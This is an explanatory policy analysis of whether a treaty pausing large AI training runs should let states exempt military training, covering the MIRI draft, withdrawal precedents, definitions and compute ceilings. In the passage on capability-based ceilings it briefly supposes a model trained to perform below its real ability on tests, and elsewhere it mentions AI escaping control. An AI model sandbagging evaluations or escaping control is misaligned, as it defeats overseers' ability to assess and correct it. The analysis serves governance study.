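# Limiting military exceptions in a treaty that pauses AI training

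## The training pause and the request to be exempted from it

A training pause is an agreement among states not to train AI models above a stated limit until agreed conditions are met. No states have concluded one. The most detailed public text is the MIRI draft, a proposed agreement published in November 2025 by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. Anyone turning such a text into a treaty has to decide whether states may train models above the limit for their armed forces. A clause that permits this is a military exception.

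A training pause would apply before a model exists, but governments have so far talked mostly about how armed forces use existing AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin) describes how discussions of autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York in 2025. The Geneva talks of November 2026 ended without binding rules, and according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), the countries there gave themselves two more years to write proposals. That same month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. He ranked it among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*,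 2026), though according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contained it.

### Training runs and why drafts count FLOP

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. These numbers start out useless. To improve them, a computer runs examples through the model, compares the results with the desired ones, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A training run is any computation that sets or changes parameters, including later fine-tuning (more training on a narrower task) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Running a finished model to get answers, which engineers call inference, doesn't change its parameters, and a training pause still allows most inference.

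The size of a run is the number of arithmetic steps in it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It follows from the hardware and the time:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. Chip capacity is measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision.

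Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the text of the MIRI draft, that they would rather limit models by their abilities. They settled for a limit on training FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, but a developer can estimate the FLOP total. A FLOP limit also gives inspectors something physical to look for, because a large run needs thousands of specialised chips, which come from a narrow supply chain and draw a lot of power.

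FLOP is only a proxy for capability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. Finke (2026) concludes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on training compute would not by itself pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would continue to advance it. Scher and colleagues accept this point and add restrictions on research. LawAI's *comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, which concern domestic law, describe compute thresholds as an excellent first filter that capability tests should complement.

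### What the MIRI draft forbids

The MIRI draft is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until they can do so safely, which Scher and colleagues think may take decades. Article II defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues set the limits on training low because nobody knows how large a training run would produce superintelligence.

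| Size of the run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval |
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Report and approval beforehand, then monitoring |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |

Post-training means any training after a model's first large run, including all further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people from using these models, and the 10^23 FLOP limit is meant to prevent large modifications.

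The main ban would cover much of the training developers were already doing in 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft estimates that there are about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP.

A state that wants to do a training run above the reporting threshold but below the ban must give the treaty's technical body its training code, supervised access to all its training data, and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing before it starts. The technical body can then ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a halt if it sees worrying behaviour. It also passes everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments. These terms are a nuisance for a hospital, but they may be unacceptable to a defence ministry whose training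 data describe its own weak points, so the demand for special treatment could arise even for runs well below the ban.

### Military sites and uses in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft contains no military exception. Article IV requires each state not to train above the limits and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so, which covers armies as well as companies. The article also allows the technical body to make exceptions for activities it deems safe, but does not mention defence.

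Articles V to XV do not exempt any military site either. Article V requires every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, whoever owns it, to be housed in a declared facility within 120 days. Article X allows short-notice "challenge inspections" of any suspected site, up to 20 a year in each country, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. The research bans in Article VIII make no exception for defence.

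Article VII comes closest to a concession. It varies the verification methods according to how sensitive a facility is for national security, but leaves the limits on training unchanged. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. In their notes, Scher and colleagues say that militaries and intelligence agencies would likely benefit, but that someone must still verify that no dangerous AI work happens at these sites.

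The word "military" appears in the operative text only in Article XII, on enforcement, where it describes what states may do to a violator, including strikes on AI hardware as a last resort.

A 2023 draft on the Effective Altruism Forum for *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap* was more explicit and banned "civilian or military" development above its threshold. The MIRI draft probably has the same effect, because its duty is general and makes no exception for defence. But a government that wanted an exemption could argue that a general duty did not cover its armed forces, and the older draft's three words rule out that argument.

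### How an exception can undo the pause

Military and civilian training use the same chips. Power draw and network traffic can help inspectors tell training from inference, but they don't show how the owner intends to use the trained model. The training methods also overlap. A model that repairs software has to read code, work out how systems fit together and write corrections, and commercial developers train models for those same skills.

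Military and civilian users often use the same model. Mother Jones reports that the Pentagon has used Claude, the commercial model of the American company Anthropic, in the war against Iran. A ministry or a favoured company can likewise use a model trained under a military exception.

A trained model is also a file that its owner can easily copy, so permission to train one model, unlike permission to build one warship, gives a state as many working copies as it has chips to run. The copies remain after the permission ends, and the state can alter them. The MIRI draft lets a state retrain a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone, so the state could adapt a narrow military model to other tasks in small steps. Scher and colleagues argue for stopping dangerous models before training because, once such a model exists, a treaty must also police inference, which is much more intrusive.

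A military exemption could also lead to the loss of control that the pause is meant to prevent. *A few comments on the proposed treaty*, a forum reply to a proposed compute cap, opposes an exemption for an international research consortium, arguing that nobody knows how to build human-level AI safely. If so, the system may escape control whether OpenAI or the US military trains it. This argument persuades only people who fear loss of control, but a government that worries more about its rival than about accidents will still dislike the exemption, because it wanted to keep the rival from having a powerful military model.

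Some writers think military AI can be handled as a separate domain. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) calls traditional arms control a poor fit and proposes an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian applications. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes monitoring and limiting compute in military AI, on the hypothesis that compute tracks particular risks more closely there than in AI generally. That hypothesis may be right, but a training pause would have to distinguish military from civilian models before they are trained, weeks or months before anyone can see how they are used.

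### Exceptions, exclusions and five limits

A military exception lets a state carry out training for defence or national security that the pause would otherwise forbid. The state remains in the treaty and has to rely on the exception for a particular run or programme, which is called an invocation. An exclusion goes further and places military activity outside the treaty, so a state does not have to report its military clusters or give access to them.

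Neither is the same as relaxing the pause. Finke uses "relaxation condition" for a condition that, once met, raises the training limit. The limit would then rise for everyone, whereas an exception raises it for only one state.

The limits of an exception depend heavily on who decides whether its conditions hold. If a clause allows training "where necessary for defence", other states can dispute whether the training is necessary. Under a self-judging clause, such as "where the state considers it necessary for defence", the state that benefits from the exception decides. The MIRI draft has a self-judging clause for withdrawal from the treaty, though not for training. Under Article XV, a state may withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

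A drafter who grants an exception can limit it in five ways:

- A ceiling is an upper limit on military training that no invocation can lift.
- Permitted purposes are a closed list of aims for which a state may invoke the exception.
- Notice obliges the state to tell others about the run, and to give reasons.
- A time limit ends each exemption on a set date or event.
- Review lets somebody else examine the invocation. That may be a council, meaning a political body of member states that discusses and votes, or dispute settlement, in which a court, tribunal or expert panel applies the treaty as law.

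### The test request

In this invented case, two rival states, A and B, have joined a training pause with the MIRI draft's limits. State A wants a new model that finds and repairs flaws in its military networks. It plans to train it using 5 × 10^24 FLOP on 4,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation.

4,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP a second

5 × 10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^18) ≈ 3.2 million seconds, or about 37 days

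The run is five times the size of the largest run the pause allows. It would pass the reporting threshold in under two hours and the ban threshold in just over seven days, with about 29 days of training left. Starting from an existing model would not help State A much, because the post-training limit would then apply and the cluster would reach it in about 18 hours.

Governments have motives to request such an exemption. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 that instructs the military and the intelligence community to adopt AI faster.

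State B suspects that State A is really building a general-purpose model. It has some reason to, since the planned run is as large as the one that produced gpt-oss-120B, also a general-purpose model. The length of the run would not show how much training took place, because the same chips could perform two and a half times as many operations in the same 37 days if they used 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the speed of an H100, and ran at 50% utilisation. State A may be entirely sincere, but State B would see much the same thing from outside either way. State B may not even be sure of finding the cluster by itself. Scher and colleagues think that 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to locate but are unsure about 1,000, and State A has 4,000.

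Under the MIRI draft, State A could not lawfully go ahead without a carve-out or an amendment. Article II presumes that unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence. Article XII would then allow State B to respond to credible evidence, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or an attack on the chips. State A could withdraw instead, but it would have to give 12 months' notice for a 37-day run and, during those months, hand over the 4,000 chips or make them permanently inoperable.

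## Deciding whether to exempt military training, and who may claim the exemption

Drafters can bind armed forces to the pause as strictly as companies, exempt military training entirely, or let states claim an exemption under certain conditions. This choice determines which clusters the treaty covers, so inspection, chip counting and enforcement all depend on it. If the treaty treats military training differently, it also needs a test for telling a military training run from a civilian one, which is difficult when armed forces buy their AI from companies that also sell to the public.

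### No exception

If armed forces get no special treatment, inspectors only have to measure the size of a training run, not judge its purpose. Companies gain nothing by calling their work defence. Each government also knows that its rival's armed forces are under the same limit as its own.

The 2023 draft of *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap* goes furthest in refusing a military exemption. It forbids civilian and military owners alike to develop, possess or use AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, so an army would have to give up any such models it already had. A separate paragraph bans human-level AI for civilian and military purposes, whatever the size of the training run. The inspection rules are less developed. States would report their own large concentrations of chips, but the draft leaves the rules for outside investigators to later negotiations, where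 defence ministries could again ask for the special treatment that the main text denies them.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would audit every model above a compute threshold during its development. If they found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure that development paused. The treaty would "ideally" cover public and private developers and both civilian and military use, which leaves room for a version that exempts military use. Military audits would also be awkward because the more intrusive tests need access to a model's inner workings, and Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that an institute may get such access only to models from its own country. Other states would then have to trust a country's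 own institute to judge its military models.

Under a treaty with no military exception and the MIRI draft's limits, State A could keep using existing models to look for flaws in its networks. With approval, it could also train a new model with up to 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the compute it wants. A government that insisted on the larger run would have to break the treaty or leave it.

### Withdrawal as the way out

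The MIRI draft and the 2023 draft take most of the wording of their withdrawal clauses from Article X of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under that article, as given in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a state may leave if it concludes that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have endangered its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to all other parties and the UN Security Council, and state what those events are.

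Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace the withdrawal clause to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The NPT's drafters added the requirements to notify the Security Council and give reasons. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) stress that the right to leave is therefore qualified. The qualification is fairly weak, though, because the departing state itself decides whether events are grave enough to justify leaving.

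North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It first gave notice in 1993 but suspended it one day before the three-month notice period ended. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it argued that it had already served the notice period. The UN background paper *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) recounts that the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency responded a month later by declaring North Korea in further non-compliance and reporting it to the Security Council. When the paper was written, the NPT's members had issued no statement on the withdrawal itself. A drafter can prevent the dispute over notice by adding a sentence that requires a state that suspends its notice to restart the full period if it decides to withdraw again.

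A notice period also has to be long compared with the activity it delays. State A's run takes 37 days. If State A gave notice today, it could have the finished model in about four months under the NPT's three-month period, seven under the 2023 draft's six-month period, and thirteen under the MIRI draft's twelve-month period. It would need longer than that under the MIRI draft, which would also take away its chips in the meantime. Withdrawal would also let every company in State A train without limit, not just allow this run, and State B would have little reason to stay in.

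### The departures from the landmine treaty

The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines, shows what can happen to a ban without a military exception when its members feel threatened. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes the treaty's core as short and absolute. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make or keep such mines, and they may not attach reservations. This has worked for most of them. Global Rift, citing the annual Landmine Monitor report, says 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all.

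By 1 December 2025 the convention had 166 members, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Five of them, all near Russia, had given notice that they would withdraw.

| State | Notice | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
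| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

The convention requires a departing state to explain why it is leaving, and the UN passed the explanations on to the other members. Estonia wanted "the broadest possible flexibility of action" (United Nations, *Estonia*, 2025). Latvia argued that no alternative could replace what mines add to its defences (United Nations, *Latvia*, 2025). Lithuania made the most detailed military case, describing mines as a way to slow an invading army along prepared barrier lines and wear down its soldiers. It also pointed out that Ukraine's membership did not stop Russia from mining Ukrainian land (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2025). Finland wrote of preparing for long-lasting,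 large-scale warfare (United Nations, *Finland*, 2025). Poland complained of a "military asymmetry" that hostile states could exploit (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025).

These governments had practical plans for mines. On the day Lithuania left the Ottawa Convention, its Ministry of National Defence announced that the country could now buy or manufacture them. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs wrote in *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* that planning to reintroduce them could begin. By October 2026 Finland intended to acquire a million, according to Overton (2026) in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*.

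Poland's case offers evidence both for and against the idea that a limited exception would have kept the five states in the mine-ban treaty. The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* reports that Poland's deputy defence minister told the Associated Press that Poland would stockpile mines but lay them only under a "realistic threat of Russian aggression". A clause that allowed stocks in peacetime and use against an invader might have covered that. But Poland had also told the other members in June 2025 that "effective disarmament cannot be one-sided", and no exception could have made Russia a member. State A's position differs because its rival is a member of the AI treaty.

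The absolute ban also kept some states from joining. Abramson writes that the United States never joined because it argued that it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula.

### Leaving during a war

Article 20(3) of the Ottawa Convention requires six months' notice to withdraw, but if the departing state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, "the withdrawal shall not take effect before the end of the armed conflict". The NPT lacks this rule, but the Convention on Cluster Munitions has it, and the United Nations (2024) notice of Lithuania's withdrawal from that convention repeats it.

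The rule did not affect the five departing states, which were at peace, but it was an obstacle for Ukraine, which was fighting a full-scale war. In July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the convention. Its one-sentence notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), refers to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the general treaty on how treaties work, without naming an article. UN News (2025) reports that the Landmine Monitor disputed the legal basis and cited indications of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025. In December 2025 the other members recorded that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation and consequently its obligations" (quoted in Abramson). They also called on Ukraine to engage further within the convention, so in practice Ukraine is still a member but does not consider itself bound for now.

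A drafter might want this rule in a training pause, since a government will most want a stronger model, and take the least care in training it, during a war. But the rule encourages early exits, because a state that expects a war has to leave before it starts. Five early exits are a setback for a convention with 166 members, whereas a training pause depends on the few states that can do large training runs and would probably not survive the loss of one of them.

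If the drafter still decides against any exception, the treaty will have to rely heavily on its withdrawal clause. That clause should set a notice period several times longer than a large training run, keep inspectors in place until the last day of that period, and specify clearly whether a state may suspend its duties in wartime.

### Full exclusion

Excluding military training would let defence ministries keep their secrets and spare negotiators the argument over which military purposes are legitimate. The treaty would still restrain the companies that do most of the world's large training runs. There is some precedent for this, since the two best-known legal texts on AI both leave defence out.

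The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI products and their use, excludes AI systems where, and in so far as, someone sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" doing so (Article 2(3)). The exclusion therefore covers private contractors as well as armies. The word "exclusively" limits it. The Act's introductory recitals explain that a system with both military and civilian purposes stays under the Act, and that a military system comes under it once somebody puts it to civilian use.

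The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, also from 2024, is a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law that treats defence and national security differently. Article 3, paragraph 4 excludes defence entirely: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Under paragraph 2, a state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and its democratic institutions. An intelligence agency therefore has some obligations under Article 3 that an army does not.

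Neither text is much of a precedent for a training pause. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Council of Europe's statute puts national defence outside the organisation's remit, so the negotiators in both cases were repeating an existing limit on what their institution may do. States that negotiate a training pause to protect their security are under no such limit. Both texts also deal mainly with systems in use. A regulator can apply a word like "exclusively" to a product on the market by looking at who buys it, but a model still in training has no buyers.

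If the military exclusion used the EU's wording, State A could start its training run without telling anyone, and State B would have no right to be notified or to inspect. The treaty would apply again if State A later released the model to its companies, but the training the treaty is meant to prevent would already be over.

### What exclusion did to military emissions

Climate treaties show how excluding military activity affects what other states know about it. When governments concluded the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, they also decided to leave emissions from multilateral military operations under the UN Charter out of national totals, along with emissions from fuel for international shipping and aviation, which includes fuel for many military journeys. The Paris Agreement of 2015 does not mention armed forces. Governments are supposed to count the fuel their forces burn at home, but many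 merge the figures with civilian categories or withhold them as confidential.

As a result, outsiders have to estimate military emissions. *Estimating the Military's Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Parkinson and Cottrell, 2022) attributes about 5.5% of global emissions to the world's armed forces and their suppliers, with a range from 3.3% to 7.0%. The range is still this wide a quarter of a century after Kyoto. Some of these emissions do appear in national reports, because arms factories are counted as ordinary industry, but nobody can calculate the military total from what governments report.

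The exceptions come from national law. Crawford, in *Pentagon Fuel Use, Climate Change, and the Costs of War* (2019), estimated that the US military emitted about 59 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2017. She could do so because American agencies report their fuel use to the Department of Energy. A state that publishes such data under its own law can stop at any time.

Gaps of this kind would do more damage to a training pause. Scientists can measure the total carbon dioxide in the air whatever governments report, even if they can't tell who emitted it, but there is no comparable measurement of the world's total AI training. The pause would depend on counting chips, and a military exclusion would weaken the civilian count too, because a state that could not account for 4,000 chips could simply say its army had them. If drafters have to exclude the armed forces from the training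 limits, the armed forces should still have to declare their chips and clusters.

### A limited exception

With a limited exception, State B would learn of the run and could object to it specifically. State A's companies would stay under the pause, and inspectors would keep their access to its civilian clusters. State A would be in breach if the run proved larger than it had declared, whereas under an exclusion it would have declared nothing.

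Under the exception, State B has to accept a rival's military model at five times the civilian limit, and will probably want one of its own. Lawyers can also try to stretch every condition in the clause. Even so, the landmine and emissions records both favour an exception over the alternatives. The five states that left the Ottawa Convention had no option short of withdrawal, and under the climate treaties, states lost track of the activity that had been left out. An exception avoids both problems, provided that its conditions hold. This is a judgement about this kind of treaty, and a drafter who thinks that a single military run could end in a loss of control should still prefer no exception, despite the risk of withdrawals.

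### What makes a training run military

The exception needs a definition of a military training run, which is difficult to write because the companies that supply AI to the US military also sell closely related models to the public. In June and July 2025, the US Department of Defense awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for military and administrative tasks. In December 2025, the department opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gave its staff access to Google's Gemini models.

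A treaty could base the military exemption on who owns the chips, who pays for the training, who will use the model, or where the training takes place. These tests give the same result only in the simplest case.

| Training run | Owner of the chips | Funder | Expected user | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry trains on its own cluster at a base | Military | Military | Military | Military |
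| A company trains under a defence contract in its own data centre | Civilian | Military | Military | Civilian |
| A company trains at its own expense and sells to everyone, including the army | Civilian | Civilian | Both | Civilian |

A drafter should ask who controls the chips during training, because that may not be their owner. A company can sell its chips to the ministry on paper and keep operating them, or the ministry can rent a company's chips for the length of a training run. Inspectors can check ownership fairly easily from purchase records and a chip registry, and can partly establish control from who holds the passwords and who gives the staff orders.

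Funding is the weakest test, because training costs so little compared with defence budgets that a ministry could make almost any company's run "military" by paying for it. State A's run needs about 3.6 million chip-hours (4,000 chips for 37 days). If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the computing costs roughly $7 million, and a single $200 million agreement could pay for it 28 times.

A test based on who will use the model comes closest to the exemption's purpose, but at the time of training that use is only planned. The test is also far too broad if any military user is enough, because once a defence ministry gives its staff a commercial chatbot, training the next version of that chatbot would qualify too.

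The site is the easiest thing for inspectors to verify. They can see a fence and a power line, and a treaty can list the places where exempt training may happen. But inspectors can't learn anything about the model from its location, and a government can quickly declare a commercial data centre to be a military site.

Suppose a company in State A wants to train a general-purpose model for its paying customers, and the pause forbids it. The defence ministry signs a contract with the company for a tool that repairs military networks. The ministry pays for the computing, leases a hall in the company's data centre and posts guards at the door. The run then passes the tests for funder, user and site, and the lease may satisfy a loosely worded ownership test as well. When the training ends, the ministry gets its tool and the company keeps a copy of the model, which it adapts for the civilian market.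 Both can truthfully claim that the run had a military purpose, because the tool does repair military networks.

The weak point in this scheme is the company's copy. If the company can't keep the model, it has much less to gain from the label. A definition should therefore require all the tests at once and extend them to the finished model. A clause could read:

> A State Party may invoke this Article for a training run only if its armed forces (a) control all the chips throughout the run, (b) pay the run's full cost from the defence budget, (c) conduct the run at a site the State has declared, and (d) alone hold and use the resulting model and every model derived from it.

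Even with such a clause, contractors' engineers would learn which methods worked and take that knowledge back to their civilian projects. The clause would also be harder for some states to follow than for others. A government with large laboratories of its own could comply easily, but one that relies on private developers, as the United States largely does, would have to rent whole clusters and bring the companies' engineers into its own program. American negotiators would probably press to loosen point (a), but point (d) is the more important one to keep because it removes the commercial reward.

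### Who may invoke the exception

Only a state should be able to invoke the exception, and only through one office that it names in advance, such as its foreign ministry. If a company or an army command could invoke it, the government could later disown the claim. Inspectors at a data centre need only ask whether the named office has invoked the exception, and a contractor that cannot produce the invocation is in breach.

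The treaty must also settle which parts of the state can use the exception. The EU's Article 2(3) groups military, defence and national security purposes together, and a pause with that wording would let intelligence agencies, and perhaps the police, train above the limit. The Council of Europe separates defence from national security, which is more useful to a drafter, who could then limit the exception to the armed forces. That exception would cover State A's request, which concerns military networks, but not a request to protect the power grid, even though an enemy might attack the grid first.

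If State A could have its model trained in an allied country, each government might claim that the other was responsible for it. The simplest rule is that the state where the chips are located must invoke the exception and admit the inspectors, while the state that receives the model must accept the same limits on its use. Chips in a country outside the treaty should never qualify for the exception.

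Some proposals would let no individual state train above the limit, and would reserve the largest runs for a joint international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues review several of these, including one that reserves runs from as little as 10^23 FLOP, but their own treaty grants no such exemption. A joint laboratory may suit medical or safety research, but it would be of little use to State A for military work, because State A would have to show the flaws in its military networks to researchers from State B.

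State A's request passes the four-part test if its own forces run the cluster and keep the model. If State A hires a company, the company's engineers may do the work, but only on chips under military control, and the company cannot keep a copy of the model. State B's main suspicion would remain, because a general-purpose model held by an army passes the test just as a narrow one does.

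## Setting a ceiling that binds military training too

The definition of a military training run doesn't keep out general-purpose models, so the exception also needs a ceiling, set above the civilian limit of 10^24 FLOP. Up to the civilian limit, armed forces train on the same terms as everyone else. Between that limit and the ceiling, a state may train if it invokes the exception and meets the conditions. Above the ceiling, no state may train for any reason. If the ceiling is 10^25 FLOP, State A's request for 5 × 10^24 FLOP falls within it.

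The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, lets the technical body grant exceptions for training runs above 10^24 FLOP, for purposes such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, unless the United States or China vetoes them. An earlier version, on the website If Anyone Builds It, required a two-thirds vote of the treaty's council instead. Neither version limits how far above 10^24 FLOP these runs can go, so simply adding defence to the list of purposes would create a military exception with no ceiling.

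### Four ways to state the ceiling

The simplest ceiling limits the FLOP in each training run. A state can check its plans against this limit before training starts. Inspectors don't need to see the training data, but they do need to know how many chips the run uses, how fast they work and for how long. The MIRI draft counts FLOP either as 16-bit equivalents or as operations in the number format used, whichever total is higher, so a state can't lower its count just by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

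Deciding what counts as one run is difficult. A state could train to just below the ceiling, declare the model finished, and then start a "new" run from the same parameters. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would stop one long continuation, but Articles II and IV don't specify whether several short ones are counted together. A drafter can close this gap by counting all the training of a model and of any earlier model it started from. If State A starts from gpt-oss-120B, which took about as much training as its planned run, the total comes to 10^25 FLOP, with nothing left for later updates. The count will sometimes be rough, because many developers don't publish their training compute.

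The clause should also mention reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from many attempts at a task. Otherwise, a state could argue that producing the attempts is inference and leave most of the computation out of its total.

A limit on each state's total per year prevents it from training one model after another. At the planned speed, State A's 4,000 chips can perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, enough for five models at the ceiling. An annual limit of 10^25 FLOP would allow only one of these, or two of the size State A has asked for. But a state could still train one model over five years, using each year's full allowance, so the treaty would also need a limit per model. Inspectors would have more work too, because they would have to account for all the armed forces' clusters throughout the year. The count would have to leave out very small runs, because the MIRI draft doesn't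 require states to report runs of up to 10^22 FLOP. A thousand of those would add up to 10^25 FLOP, as much as the annual limit itself.

Chips are the easiest thing to count because inspectors can match serial numbers against a register without seeing any code or data. However, the number of chips determines how fast a state can train, not how much it trains in total. Scher and colleagues regard 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation as realistic but optimistic. At that speed, about 320 H100-equivalents can perform 10^25 FLOP in a year, so a chip limit would have to be about that low to keep a state within that annual total, far below the 4,000 that State A has.

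A chip limit is the only one of the four that restricts how much computation a state can use to run a finished model. This matters because a model often gives better answers if it computes for longer. Scher and colleagues see early signs, starting with OpenAI's o-series models, that this may make the size of a training run less important. Once its training run ends, State A could use about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day on its cluster to run the model. Armed forces would resist a chip limit because it would also restrict their use of models that the pause allows.

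A drafter can still use a chip count to check a FLOP limit. About 3,200 chips cannot perform more than 10^25 FLOP in 37 days, even at the optimistic speed, so inspectors could confirm compliance by counting chips and days, without trusting State A's records. They could not do this with 4,000 chips, because the cluster could reach 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in the same period.

The last option is to limit measured capability, for instance by forbidding any military model that can break into a defended network without human help. This comes closest to limiting what worries other states, and it covers gains from better algorithms and post-training. It also covers gains from running a model with more compute, if testers let the model run for long enough. But nobody can test a model before it is trained, so by the time testers find that a model exceeds the limit, the state already has it. Testers would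 also need to question State A's model, and its answers might reveal flaws in State A's military networks. State A could train the model to perform below its real ability on the test.

| Ceiling | Most that State A's cluster could train in a year at the planned speed |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP per model | Five models of 10^25 FLOP each |
| 10^25 FLOP per state per year | One model of 10^25 FLOP |
| 4,000 chips | One model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
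| Measured capability | Up to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, if no model fails a test first |

The best ceiling probably combines a FLOP limit per model with a FLOP limit per year, and uses a chip count to check both. Capability tests are more useful for deciding when to halt a run than for defining the ceiling.

### How better algorithms loosen a fixed ceiling

Because the FLOP needed for a given capability keep falling, a ceiling that stays at 10^25 FLOP permits stronger models every year. The size of the effect follows from a simple formula:

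equivalent in today's FLOP = actual FLOP × (yearly efficiency gain)^years

If efficiency improves threefold a year, a training run at the 10^25 FLOP ceiling two years from now will achieve what takes 10^25 × 3^2 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP today. If it improves sixfold a year, the equivalent is 10^25 × 6^2 = 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

Recent estimates suggest that the computing needed to train an equivalent model falls about threefold a year. Scher and colleagues use this rate, as does *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and only about 1,000 in 2024. Recent estimates also suggest that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. That doesn't raise a FLOP ceiling, but it lets more states afford to reach it.

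The sixfold rate is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which relates models' estimated capabilities to their training FLOP and release dates. On its capability scale, better methods add 0.297 points a year with training FLOP held constant, and multiplying the FLOP by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 points. One year of better methods therefore raises capability as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

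This estimate is very uncertain. Calculations based on three families of models range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. For the most advanced models, the central estimate is ninefold a year, with a range from threefold to fortyfold. Much of the spread comes from the contribution of compute itself (the 0.168 figure), which is much lower for Meta's Llama 3.1 models than for the earlier Llama models. In two years' time, a run at the ceiling would be equivalent to 10^25 FLOP today if there were no improvement, or to 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP if the improvement were fiftyfold a year.

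Progress is also less even than a yearly average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold in ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. It finds that for small runs of about 10^16 FLOP, the gain over those ten years could be only twentyfold, less than the gain from better hardware. At the scale of 2023 models, the change in network design from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gain, calculated logarithmically. Most of the rest comes from balancing model size and training data better. A ceiling could therefore hold for several years and then lose much of its effect after a single new idea is published.

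### Whether a research pause would slow this

The MIRI draft bans research that would make training more efficient. Scher and colleagues think such a ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would also be limited to techniques on an approved list. If *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right that the large efficiency gains appear only in large runs, the limits on training would also help, because researchers confined to small experiments would struggle to find or confirm those gains.

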